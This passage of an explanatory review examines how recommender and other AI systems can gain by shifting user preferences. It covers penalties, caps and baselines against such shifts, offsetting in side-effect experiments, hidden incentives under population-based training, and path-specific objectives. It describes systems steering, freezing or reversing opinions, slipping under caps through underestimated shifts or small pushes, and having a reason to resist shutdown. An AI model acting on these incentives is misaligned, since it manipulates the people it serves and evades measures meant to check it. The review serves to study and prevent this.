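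Designers could check a finished policy with a second user model trained on different data, although both models might share the same mistakes. A post on the forum LessWrong, *on preference manipulation in reward learning processes*, discusses AI systems that learn their goals from human feedback, such as a cooking assistant that could save itself work by persuading its owner to want toast instead of cake. It proposes having a person inspect the simulated user's new preferences. The inspector would see only the new preferences and not the content that caused them, so she would not be exposed to the influence. According to the post, this may not yet be feasible for preferences about complex topics.

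D also misses changes that don't affect the value of the items a person picks. In the simulated environment, an item's value is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preferences. An item at 130 degrees is therefore worth 0.87 to both a user at 100 degrees and a user at 160. A recommender could move someone from 100 to 160 degrees while she picks only items at 130, and D would be zero if her safe preferences had stayed at 100. Someone who watches only cooking videos could also lose all interest in politics without increasing D.

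The formula has another gap, which would remain even if the user model were perfect. Suppose a user values a politics video at 0.5 and would still do so under both safe shifts. The feed then makes her more partisan, so that she values the same video at 0.8. The equally weighted score rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The penalty removes two-thirds of the gain, but the system still scores higher by strengthening a taste she already had. The same is true for any ν₁ and ν₂ that add up to less than 1. Real tastes can become stronger, but preferences in the 2022 experiment could change only in direction, which made this type of steering much harder.

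A measure of the whole preference vector, such as the ordinary distance between u_t(π) and u_t(safe), would register all of these changes. But it would require estimates of how much people like things they seldom see, and their choices contain little information about this.

Finally, a system can influence people through something nobody measures. It might make them anxious, give them a false belief or get them into the habit of opening the app at night. It can also affect a choice by how it arranges the options. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, tested this with simulated users who rated every document separately before any recommender could influence them. Programs that arranged a whole list at once got more clicks than programs that scored each document alone, but a smaller share of the clicks went to documents the users had originally favoured. One program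 did this by exploiting a comparison effect, in which people are more likely to choose an item after seeing similar but worse ones in the same list. The user's tastes need not change, so a penalty on preference shifts would not prevent this kind of influence.

Deployed recommenders also keep learning after designers approve them, as the algorithm did in the sleep-reminder experiment that Luo studied. A shift estimated before launch applies only to the policy used at launch, so designers would have to repeat the estimate whenever the system retrains.

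### A fixed limit on influence

Zhu and colleagues conclude that designers should treat recommendation as an optimization problem with a constraint on manipulation. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, write down such a constraint, which they call bounded influence. They regard changes in preference as natural and are concerned about large or rapid changes driven mainly by an AI system. Their constraint compares average preferences under the system's policy π with average preferences under a baseline policy π₀:

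Δ(t) = d( E[u_t(π)], E[u_t(π₀)] )

The function d is some measure of distance. A policy is acceptable only if Δ(t) is at most δ_max at every step and the sum of Δ(t) over the whole period is at most B, the influence budget.

Suppose a recommender moves a user's taste for politics away from the baseline by 0.02 a day for ten days, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then holds the gap at 0.2 until day 30. The daily gaps add up to 1.1 over the first ten days and 4.0 over the next twenty, so the recommender uses 5.1 of its budget. If the gap of 0.2 appeared only on day 30, the recommender would use just 0.2. The amount used therefore depends on how long a shift lasts as well as how large it is. That is reasonable for a shift that later fades, but a shift near the end of the period uses very little of the budget, even if it turns out to be permanent.

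Kanwal and Tran intend the per-step limit to control the speed of change, but it caps Δ(t), which is the total gap from the baseline at time t, not the amount by which the gap grew in that step. If δ_max is 0.2, the recommender can open the full gap of 0.2 in one day. To control speed, the limit would have to restrict how much the gap can grow from one step to the next.

Averaging creates another loophole. If a feed is equally likely to move a person from 0.5 to 0.2 or to 0.8, her expected preference is still 0.5. If the baseline is also 0.5, Δ is zero, even though the feed is certain to change her preference. Designers could avoid this by measuring how far each possible outcome is from the baseline and then averaging those distances.

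The proposal includes no experiment and doesn't specify the baseline, the distance measure or either limit. It does suggest comparing how people choose in a fixed situation, which is a practical way to measure influence when preferences can't be observed. For example, a platform could show the same test slate every month to users of the old and new recommenders. This wouldn't require a choice model, but it would detect only changes that affect choices from that slate.

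### When reward can outbid a penalty

If a penalty subtracts λ from the reward for each unit of shift, the system still gains from any shift that adds more than λ per unit before the penalty. How much it influences people therefore depends on how much reward that influence brings, which designers may not know in advance.

In the 2022 results, which system scores highest depends on the penalty weight ν. Suppose designers chose among the four systems trained with perfect knowledge and gave both versions of D the same weight. At the paper's weight of 1/3, the penalized long-horizon system scores highest. At any weight below about 0.12, the unpenalized long-horizon system does, despite having by far the largest shift. If steering produced more engagement, preventing it would require a higher weight. A cap on D would exclude the unpenalized long-horizon system no matter how much engagement it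 produced.

A penalty can work like a cap if the penalty for the smallest forbidden shift is larger than any reward the system could gain from it. This requires the reward to have an upper limit. If the same penalty rate applies to small, harmless shifts, they are also penalized heavily. Designers can avoid this by penalizing only the part of the shift above the cap.

A fixed penalty weight λ can also make a good compromise unreachable. Suppose a platform has three possible policies. One causes no shift and gets 100 clicks, another causes a shift of 0.1 and gets 104, and the last causes a shift of 0.3 and gets 120. A cap of 0.1 selects the policy with 104 clicks. No penalty weight can select it, because λ would have to be below 40 for it to outscore the policy with no shift and above 80 for it to outscore the policy with 120 clicks.

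Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that the same problem can arise whenever the trade-off curve bends the wrong way. They recommend caps for non-negotiable requirements. One way to train with a cap is the Lagrangian method, which raises the penalty's weight while the system exceeds the limit and lowers it when the system is safely below. In one of their experiments, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to a certain class. None of 20 fixed penalty weights brought it within a percentage point of that target. The Lagrangian method did so with 15 of 20 settings for how fast the weight adjusts, and reached an accuracy of 84%, compared with 74% for the closest fixed penalty. A finer search might have found a fixed weight that worked, as the researchers acknowledge, but each attempt requires another training run.

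They also argue that a published cap makes a company easier to hold accountable than a penalty does. A company can weaken a penalty by lowering its weight, which looks like routine tuning, whereas raising the cap is a visible change of policy. Outsiders can also check whether the system complies with the cap. This seems particularly relevant to preference shifts, because the company that sets the limit also profits from the engagement.

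The main argument for a penalty over a cap is that nobody knows where to set the cap. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties may suit quantities with no clear threshold, and preference change is arguably such a quantity. A cap also gives the system no reason to reduce influence that is already below the limit, so a system that benefits from shifting preferences will tend to shift them as far as the cap allows. Designers could combine the two by applying a modest penalty to all estimated influence and capping the total.

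Penalties and caps both depend on an accurate estimate of the shift. For the unpenalized system trained in simulation, the user model estimated the shift from random-feed preferences at 5.01 (6.49 − 1.48), but the true shift was 8.23. This system would have wrongly passed a cap of 6. Under a cap, higher engagement can't compensate for an excessive shift, but a system can still pass if its shift is underestimated. Designers could lower the cap to leave a margin for error, but they would need to know how large the errors are for policies that nobody has deployed. Ramirez and colleagues add that a system can satisfy a constraint on its training data and still violate it on new data. Similarly, a penalty can keep shifts small on the training data but fail to do so on new data.

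### The lack of tests on real users

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a preference-shift penalty or cap on real users. The penalized recommenders from 2022 served only artificial users. So did the systems that Zhu and colleagues compared, although they based two of their four environments on real data. Several studies of real users provide parts of what such a test would need.

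Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, analysed Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 using a measure of how difficult it is for users to change their preferences. Among users who did change, the difficulty rose significantly over the period. This shows that researchers can track a quantity related to preference change in real data, but the trend alone can't show that Amazon's recommendations caused it, and the study had no penalty to evaluate.

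*Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues at Google, 2024) used simulated users to test ways of asking new YouTube Music customers about their tastes. The simulations reliably predicted how the methods performed on key metrics with real customers. This is encouraging for the general approach, but predicting the results of a short sign-up process is much easier than predicting how someone's tastes will change over months.

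*WatchLens* (2026) presents a platform on which researchers can run their own video recommendation policies with real participants. In its case study, two groups each spent two days with a policy that favoured similar videos and two days with one that favoured diverse videos, in opposite orders. The feed, the pool of videos and the interface stayed the same. Participants returned to the main feed more often under the diverse policy but left the platform at about the same rate under both. The study measured viewing behaviour and session length, not preferences.

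A test of the penalty could use a similar design, with one group on a penalized recommender, another on an unpenalized one and a third on random content. All three groups would need to choose from the same test slates before the trial, at the end and again some weeks later. The trial would also need to run for much longer than four days. Using a platform's existing recommender for the unpenalized group would avoid exposing people to a new influence. But if that recommender optimizes over a short horizon, the trial would leave out the long-horizon training that shifted preferences most in simulation.

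## Choosing the baseline that a shift is measured against

Every penalty or cap on preference change needs a baseline to measure the change against. Even a simple measure of change since January uses January's preferences as its baseline. A badly chosen baseline can give a system a reason to manipulate people that it would not have had without the penalty.

Researchers first worked through this problem for side-effect penalties, which discourage robots and other agents from disrupting their surroundings while they do a task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as

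task reward − β · d(s, s′)

Here s is the actual state of the world, s′ is the baseline state, d measures the difference between them, and β is the penalty's weight. A preference-shift penalty has the same form, with people's preferences in place of the state of the world.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the measured shift depends on s′. In January, 40% of a news app's users support a new tram line. Without the app, support would rise to 50% by June and stay there. In June the app publishes an accurate guide to the plan at users' request, and support rises to 60%. With a random feed, which would seldom show local news, support would have reached only 45%. The table gives the shift at the end of June, in percentage points, measured against three baselines.

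| Baseline | Baseline support | App holds support at 40% | App leaves it at 50% | Guide raises it to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | 40% | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Random feed | 45% | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| No-op policy from the start | 50% | 10 | 0 | 10 |

### Initial preferences and freezing

If the baseline is people's initial preferences, the app does best by keeping support for the tram at 40%. If it leaves people alone, support rises by 10 points and the app is penalized for the change, although it did nothing to cause it. The app can avoid this penalty by showing stories that put people off the tram.

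Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this fault in a simulated sushi restaurant. A dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, and the agent earns 50 points for reaching a certain square, which it can do just as quickly without touching the dish. With no penalty, the agent mostly left the dish alone and scored 0.8, on a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour. With a penalty measured from the starting state, it took the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it, and scored 0. This happened with two of the three measures of difference they tested. The third avoided it only because its penalty was at the maximum whatever the agent did.

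*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a related failure called lock-in. In one example, Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when a system learns his preferences. If the system continues to serve those initial preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories and will draw him back if he loses interest. Asking him again every few months may not help, because he may say he wants more of the same.

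### Doing nothing from the start, and offsetting

A no-op policy always takes no action. If the baseline is what people would want now if the app had followed such a policy since January, the app incurs no penalty for the drift to 50%. After the guide, however, support is 60% and the baseline is 50%, so the app incurs a penalty every month for the 10-point gap. It has already received its reward for the guide, and it can escape the penalty by running stories that push support back down to 50%, a behavior researchers call offsetting.

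Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated offsetting in an experiment that also used a conveyor belt. They gave an agent 50 points for taking a vase off the belt before it fell off the end and broke. With most versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the points and put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counted as a deviation from the baseline. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98, while those that put the vase back scored 0. The versions that reliably avoided offsetting penalized only irreversible changes, so they did not penalize moving the vase. Designers could try to penalize only irreversible changes of opinion, but they would seldom know which changes were irreversible.

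Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, observed both faults when they used a different measure of side effects. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalizes an action according to how much it changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. When they used the starting state as the baseline, the agent blocked a pallet that was on its way to a person. When they used inaction from the start, the agent put the vase back on the belt.

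An agent should sometimes undo its own effects, which is known as offsetting. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), a forum post by Krakovna, gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping and should close it behind itself. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) argue in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that offsetting is desirable when it removes a by-product of doing the task and undesirable when it removes the task's result. They call the problem unsolved because existing baselines allow either both kinds of offsetting or neither.

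The distinction is especially awkward for opinions. The app's task was to inform people, so strictly speaking the rise in support is a by-product. But to remove it, the app would have to counteract the effect of accurate information.

A no-op baseline can also fail when designers use it to judge outcomes instead of to measure distance. The 2022 penalty uses it this way when it values items by safe preferences. Carroll and Foote's paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will never try without encouragement and would dislike the life once he had it. A system that judges outcomes by the preferences he would have had without the system will push him into poetry, which changes what he wants and makes him unhappy. A penalty on the distance between his actual and natural preferences would count against that change.

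### Doing nothing from now on, and small pushes

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent offsetting. It compares each of the agent's actions with doing nothing at that step only. The app is penalized for the 10-point shift in June, when the guide changes people's minds. In July the baseline is already 60%, because support would stay there if the app did nothing more, so the app has no difference left to offset. With this baseline, the agent did not block the pallet, and it rescued the vase without putting it back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant in a later version of their paper, and it also avoided both faults.

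Now suppose the app gains from support for the tram and pushes it up by one point a month. After 20 months support is at 80%, but no monthly comparison has shown a shift of more than one point. A cap of two points a month would allow every push. A penalty that grows with the square of the shift would penalize gradual steering much less than sudden steering. The total penalty would be 20 units for 20 pushes of one point, and 400 for a single push of 20 points.

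Under the stepwise baseline, even a penalty proportional to the shift becomes weak over time. Suppose each extra point of support earns the app a reward of r a month, and the penalty is λ per point. With the no-op baseline from the start, the penalty applies every month for as long as the extra point lasts, so a push is worthwhile only if r is greater than λ. With the stepwise baseline, the penalty applies once but the app receives r every month, so a push is worthwhile whenever its effect lasts longer than λ/r months. If λ is 5 and r is 1, any push whose effect lasts six months is worthwhile.

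The vase and pallet experiments could not have revealed this problem, because the episodes lasted at most about 20 steps and the agents earned nothing from gradual change. The nearest demonstration is a thought experiment in Vika's post. A car accelerates towards a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. The penalty for the predicted accident applies when the car accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. Once the car is moving, it hits the pedestrian by default, so the stepwise baseline adds no further penalty for the accident and may well penalize braking. Similarly, an app that scheduled a month of one-sided stories would be penalized when it scheduled them and would then have no reason to cancel them.

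The stepwise method can detect delayed effects only by predicting them. It compares two simulated futures, one in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from the start. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that the simulation must run long enough to include the delay. That is easy for a vase a few squares from the edge, but much harder for a political conviction that may take years to form.

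Turner and colleagues explain the three side-effect baselines by what a designer relies on to arrange the world well. Using the starting state means relying on how things already are, and using inaction from the start means relying on processes that would have run without the agent. Using the stepwise baseline means relying on processes, including other people, that keep responding to what the agent does. A factory worker can pick up a box that a robot has knocked over, but when an app has changed what its users want, the people who are supposed to notice and correct the change are the ones whose judgement it has altered.

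### Is a random feed natural?

Carroll and colleagues chose a random feed as a substitute for their ideal of natural change, which was how preferences would develop in someone who had access to all content, could process it and had full control over how her own preferences changed. No such person exists to provide data, but a random feed at least prevents the recommender from selecting what the user sees.

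But someone with access to everything would search, skip what bored her and follow up what her friends mentioned, rather than pick at random. A random feed also reflects whatever people have uploaded. If a campaign group had posted four-fifths of the videos about the tram, four-fifths of the tram videos in a random feed would be theirs. Uploads in turn depend on past recommendations, since people make more of what a platform has promoted.

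In the example, the random feed has the faults of both other fixed baselines. The app gains by slowing the drift so that support stops at 45%, and after the guide it gains by pushing support down from 60%.

The main advantage of a random feed as a baseline is that a platform can observe its effects directly, as in Kalra's experiment. But users in that experiment who got random content spent less time on the platform, so the result partly reflects what they did instead. A system that reaches everyone also has no such comparison group.

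### When doing nothing is not defined

Carroll and Foote measure influence against a no-op policy, under which the AI does nothing, and assume for their analysis that one exists. A cleaning robot can easily do nothing by standing still, but a car on a winding road would crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that, with this baseline, an agent driving the car would not be penalized for spilling coffee in it, because the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway. Starting the comparison earlier doesn't always help because, as Lindner and colleagues point out, the car may already be moving when the AI takes over from a human driver.

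A news app that people rely on has the same problem. Doing nothing could mean showing a blank screen, listing stories in order of publication, keeping yesterday's ranking, or never having built the app. Suppose the baseline is a blank screen, and users faced with one would switch to a rival that campaigns against the tram, lowering support to 35%. The app could then campaign against the tram just as hard without penalty, while a balanced feed that left support at 50% would count as a shift of 15 points. A system's absence is therefore a less neutral baseline the more people depend on it.

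Even with a clearly defined baseline, the penalty can be hard to set. Lindner and colleagues observe that when small actions have large and unpredictable consequences, almost anything an agent does takes the world far from the baseline. A penalty heavy enough to prevent real harm then stops the agent from acting at all. Better prediction makes this worse because the agent foresees more of its own effects. A news app that could trace how each headline would eventually change each reader's views might have nothing it could safely publish. Measuring broad averages instead of individual readers' views would help somewhat.

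### Combining, choosing and updating baselines

One reply is to use several baselines at once, as the 2022 penalty did with initial preferences and a random feed. Suppose the tram app's penalty is the average distance of support from its initial level (40%) and from its level under a no-op policy since January (50%). The penalty is then 5 whether the app holds support at 40% or leaves it at 50%, so the app no longer gains by freezing opinion, but it doesn't lose by it either. If support is at 60%, the penalty is 15, so the app can still reduce it by 10 by pushing people back to 50%.

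Small pushes need to be measured against a baseline that doesn't move with them. Kanwal and Tran's proposed influence budget adds up the gaps from one reference policy over the whole period. Ignoring the guide, the 20 one-point pushes produce gaps of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and their total passes 100 at the 14th push, so a budget of 100 would stop the campaign. But the guide would also use up 10 points of this budget every month, which brings back the incentive to offset the guide's effect.

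Vika's post suggests changing the task reward to remove that incentive. If the app were rewarded for every month in which users stayed well informed, not just once for publishing the guide, it would lose reward by misleading them afterwards. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no clear end, and that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh the penalty for real side effects. An ongoing reward also gives the system a reason to resist being switched off, since it keeps earning reward as long as it runs.

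Vika also suggests restarting the no-op baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward, which would set it at 60% once the guide had done its work. This works only if rewards are rare. A recommender earns a reward at almost every click, so its baseline would restart constantly and in effect be the stepwise baseline.

Designers can also measure a shift against a reference policy that people have chosen, instead of against doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues suggest a policy that experts know to be safe, though they warn that designing one takes time and isn't always feasible. For educational software, Kanwal and Tran propose using a human tutor as the baseline. In a comment on Vika's post, Turner suggests training a "dumber" policy to represent what should normally happen. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply a method derived from Turner's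 to language-model agents. Their method also needs a designated cautious action in every situation.

For the news app, the reference could be a front page chosen by human editors. This solves the blank-screen problem, because editors always publish something. If support would reach 57% with their front page, the guide counts as a shift of only 3 points. But if the editors were campaigning for the tram and would have raised support to 75%, the app could do the same without penalty. Whoever picks the reference policy therefore decides which influence goes unpenalized. Using no intervention as the reference is also a choice, and Kanwal and Tran consider it inadequate where existing preferences already reflect harm such as addiction or discrimination.

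The remaining option is to update the baseline on a schedule. Naiff and Goel see a fixed time window as a possible middle ground between the no-op baseline from the start and the stepwise one. An agent would still have a reason to undo its recent effects, such as a door left open, but not its old ones. Naiff and Goel note that reversing an old change can do severe harm because people have since made decisions based on it. Three years after the guide, for example, some readers may have bought homes near the planned stops.

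With a yearly update and a cap of 5 points, the app could still move support by 5 points a year, or 50 in a decade. It would also gain by pushing just before each update, because the monthly penalty would apply only briefly before the new level became the baseline. Updating at unannounced times would make this harder to exploit. A separate ten-year cap, measured from a baseline fixed for the whole decade, would limit slow steering. But it would again penalize the app for the guide long after people had come to rely on it, so designers would have to set the cap high enough to allow such changes.

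## Removing the incentive to change preferences

A penalty makes a system's score depend on people's preferences, so a badly chosen baseline can give the system an incentive to freeze those preferences or push them back. An alternative is to train the system so that it gains nothing from changing them. The tram app would then have no incentive to raise support, hold it at 40% or undo the effect of its own guide, and designers would not have to measure how much support had changed.

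In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish removing the incentive to change preferences from forbidding change. A system without this incentive may still change preferences incidentally, but it has no incentive to preserve them either. Krueger et al. often prefer this approach to preservation because people should be able to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

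### Incentives that short-sighted training only hides

Training on the next click alone seems to remove the incentive to change preferences. In the two-topic example, it removed the reason to accept four days of fewer clicks. But Krueger and colleagues found that changing the learning algorithm can bring the incentive back even if the reward stays the same. They call an incentive hidden if it exists but the learner behaves as if it didn't, and revealed if the learner would learn to act on it with enough capacity and training.

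They tested this with a small game based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which a learner plays against its own previous move. The table shows the learner's score for the current round.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by half a point and raises the next round's by one point. A learner trained only on the current round should therefore defect, even though always cooperating scores 0 per round and always defecting scores −1/2. Cooperation is the unwanted behaviour in this test because it gives up reward now to create better conditions later, as the politics feed does.

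Ordinary short-sighted learners almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best. With large populations and frequent replacements, the learners often cooperated.

One cause is that selection can reward results over a longer period than each learner's own training covers. But learners cooperated even when selection was based on a single round. A learner that switches to defection earns 1/2 once and −1/2 in every later round, so it soon scores below learners that keep cooperating, and selection tends to replace it.

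Q-learning, which Kasirzadeh and Evans also used, sometimes failed the test without any selection. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner cooperated most of the time, although its training gave no weight to later rounds. When a learner starts defecting, it soon faces rounds that follow its own defections, where scores are low. Those scores reduce its estimate of the value of defecting until cooperation looks about as good. The researchers got this result only when they gave each learner an invented memory of a bad score for defecting and treated the first round as if it followed cooperation. Otherwise, the learners always defected.

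A company could create a similar pressure by accident if it trains recommenders only on the next click but keeps whichever version has the best monthly figures. It may then select versions that make users easier to please. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), which studies predictions that affect their own outcomes, lists population-based training and economic competition as possible sources of such an incentive.

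### Moving learners between groups of users

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment so that each one moves on before it can benefit from the changes it has made. Suppose ten recommenders serve ten groups of users. If one recommender makes its group fonder of politics on Monday, it serves a different group on Tuesday, and another recommender gets the extra clicks. The method needs more learners than there are steps between selections, so that no learner returns to the same group before the next selection.

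In the game, context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary learners. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation.

This approach did not work in a simulation of news recommendation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article always made users more interested in articles of that type, and users visited more often if the service showed them what they liked. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict each user's next click. Population-based training with 20 learners made its predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, those trained this way caused more change only if they were right more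 than 60% of the time, which suggests that less accurate ones could not exploit the incentive.

Context swapping made no significant difference to these changes. The researchers think it is unsuited to this environment because the groups of users become less alike over time, so the best recommendations for one group may be wrong for the next. Real groups of users would presumably differ from the start.

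### A graphical test for control incentives

It would be better to find incentives to change preferences before training. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) does this with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. A system has a control incentive over a variable, such as a user's opinions, if its reward depends on how its action affects that variable, with the action's other effects held fixed.

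They prove that a control incentive is possible if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the system's action through the variable to the reward. A recommender scored on clicks has such a chain:

posts shown → user's opinions → clicks

If no such chain exists, the system has no control incentive over opinions, whatever numerical values are used. If one does exist, the incentive may be large, small or absent, and the diagram can't show which. The test also depends on the diagram being right. If designers leave out the user's mood, they will miss any incentive the system has to make her anxious.

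*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) shows that a similar test works for intention. It defines intention by an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, and an agent can intentionally cause only outcomes that help it gain reward. Breaking the chain therefore also removes intent in this technical sense, although the influence may remain.

To remove this incentive, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. The predictions come from a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. In the two-topic example, this model would predict five clicks a day for the mixed feed and three for the politics feed, however long the politics feed continued. Over 30 days, the mixed feed would score 150 and the politics feed 90, so steering the user would not increase the recommender's reward, no matter how far ahead it planned.

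The model must not learn from clicks that the recommender has already influenced. If the platform retrained the model after each week on that week's clicks, the politics feed would score 3 a day in the first week and 6 a day afterwards, or 6H − 21 over H days. Steering would again give the higher total score if training optimized the score over more than 21 days and accounted for the retraining. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the platform offered it on its own.

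Researchers still use these diagrams. The applications listed in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) include preventing a recommender from polarizing its users and preventing AI systems from tampering with their own rewards.

### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends this idea to systems that act over many steps. It calls part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a good reward for it and deliberate action can easily harm it. Political beliefs are one example, since people disagree about which beliefs are better and it may be unethical to build a ranking into a machine. Asset prices are another, since the law may forbid deliberately influencing them.

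A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through the delicate state. If Z stands for the delicate state, a for the action under evaluation and ā for a default action, the system maximizes

E[ total reward under a, with Z as it would have been under ā ]

To calculate the training score, designers first estimate how the delicate state would develop under the default action. They then simulate the action being evaluated and let everything else respond to it, but replace the delicate state with their estimate. A recommender could still raise its score by finding better videos or making the app faster, but any clicks it got by changing the user's politics would not count.

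Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to estimate the delicate state. The most principled is to simulate a trusted default policy. If that is too difficult, designers can use a rule for how the state usually changes or assume it stays fixed. The estimate must not depend, even indirectly, on the action under evaluation, because that would restore the incentive to change preferences.

In their simplest example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. The person's position is the delicate state. Scores in the last column of the table include an 11-point penalty for each push, which was not applied in training.

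| Agent | Behaviour | Reward | Reward with harm counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Pushes the person, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with 10% random actions | Usually takes the long way, but takes the short way if the person is in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The path-specific agent gains nothing by pushing the person, because its training score is calculated as if the person were still on the path, and the short way then earns zero. Designers could easily have penalized pushing instead in this case, but the method is meant for cases where they can't say which changes are harmful, as with political beliefs.

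The agent with random actions sometimes pushes the person into the river by accident, then takes the short way because the person no longer blocks it. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as desirable, because the agent adapts to its circumstances without creating them. But the agent would have no reason to help the person out of the river. Similarly, a recommender that radicalized someone by accident could adapt to her new tastes and would have no reason to reverse the change.

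### Less drift, but not none

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. They kept the ten types of user and ten types of article, made ten recommendations at each of 2,000 steps, and repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. They treated users' interests as delicate, but not users' loyalty to the service, because they considered it fair to win loyalty with good recommendations.

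The recommenders' own training was already short-sighted, so the researchers changed only how population-based training scored them. The first version of the new score held users' interests at their starting values, the second let each user's favourite topic become slightly more popular at every step, and the third simulated how interests would have changed with random recommendations.

All three versions reduced the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, with the random-recommendation version doing slightly better. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, training took less than 15% longer, and loyalty changed at about the same rate as before. Context swapping looked effective at first because it slowed learning, but later it made the recommenders more accurate, and drift increased.

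But users' interests still drifted under every path-specific objective, and even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulation makes users more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender shows each user the same topics more often, so it strengthens those interests even without an incentive to do so.

The method therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate state is stable, that is, if unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but survives fumbling or even being used as a hammer. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already face competing influences, but this may not hold if one influence dominates.

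It is hard to prove that a state is stable, although one example can prove that it is unstable. Farquhar and colleagues also describe how an unstable case could arise. The content that a user finds most interesting may happen to also radicalize her, and the recommender would show it because she likes it now. A path-specific objective would count those clicks in full, since they don't depend on her becoming more radical.

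Carroll and colleagues make the same objection in their 2022 paper. They write that even systems that can't reason about manipulation can influence users in systematically undesirable ways. For example, their short-sighted recommender shifted preferences without planning to.

### Frozen models and counterfactual rewards

Several earlier proposals are path-specific objectives with different default values. Everitt and colleagues' model of the user's original preferences holds the delicate state fixed. Counterfactual rewards, which address the separate problem of an agent that could tamper with its own reward function, score the agent by the reward function that would have developed under a default policy. For example, a cooking assistant that learns its goals from its owner's feedback would be scored by the goals she would have expressed under the default policy, so it would gain nothing by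 persuading her to want toast.

Context swapping is a related but weaker method. Farquhar and colleagues describe it as using a limited pool of other environments in place of the default. Learners eventually return to environments they have changed, so the incentive weakens but does not disappear.

If designers freeze the preferences used to score choices but not those used to predict them, the system still has an incentive to influence preferences. Suppose a recommender's reward is the value, by January's preferences, of the videos a user picks. The recommender can increase its reward by keeping her tastes as they were in January, because she will then pick videos that score well. The feed still affects the reward through her current preferences and the choices that follow from them. A true path-specific objective would also simulate her choices as if she still had January's preferences.

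The 2022 penalty leaves this chain in place. One of its terms scores items using the preferences a user would have had after a random feed, which resembles a path-specific objective with a random feed as the default. But the real, influenced user picks the items, so the system can still gain by changing what she picks.

An AI system that serves fixed preferences can also hold people back, even if it has no incentive to control those preferences. Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the example of Charlie, who starts using a therapy chatbot while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained on his initial preferences may encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have questioned them. Under a path-specific objective, this would be a side effect of serving his old preferences. A default policy that let his simulated preferences develop would reduce the problem, but designers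 would have to predict how those preferences would change.

### Why experiments can't settle the score

Farquhar and colleagues show that even unlimited experiments generally can't identify a path-specific score for effects beyond a single time step. The difficulty arises when something affects both the reward and the delicate state, as a user's habit of opening an app might.

Suppose half of all users would open the app daily under the default feed, and half would under a new feed, though not necessarily the same half. Under either feed, all daily users and only daily users become interested in politics. A user clicks only if she opens the app daily and is interested in politics. The path-specific score combines her habit under the new feed with the interest she would have developed under the default one. If the same people are daily users under both feeds, half of all users count as clicking.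 If the new feed's daily users are exactly the people who would not open the app daily under the default feed, no users count as clicking.

If an experiment assigns each person to one of the two feeds, half of each group will open the app daily in both cases. Designers therefore can't use the result to determine whether the score should be one half or zero. They would need to know how the same person would have behaved under each feed over the same period.

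Designers can use a simulation to see how a person's preferences would have developed under a different feed, because they can rerun the same simulated person. But they then have to trust the simulator, and they still have to infer preferences from choices. An error in the estimated delicate state (here, the person's preferences) does not restore the incentive to control that state, as long as the estimate is independent of the system's actions. A recommender trained on a poor estimate may serve people badly, but it still has no incentive to change their preferences.

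### Approval in place of outcomes

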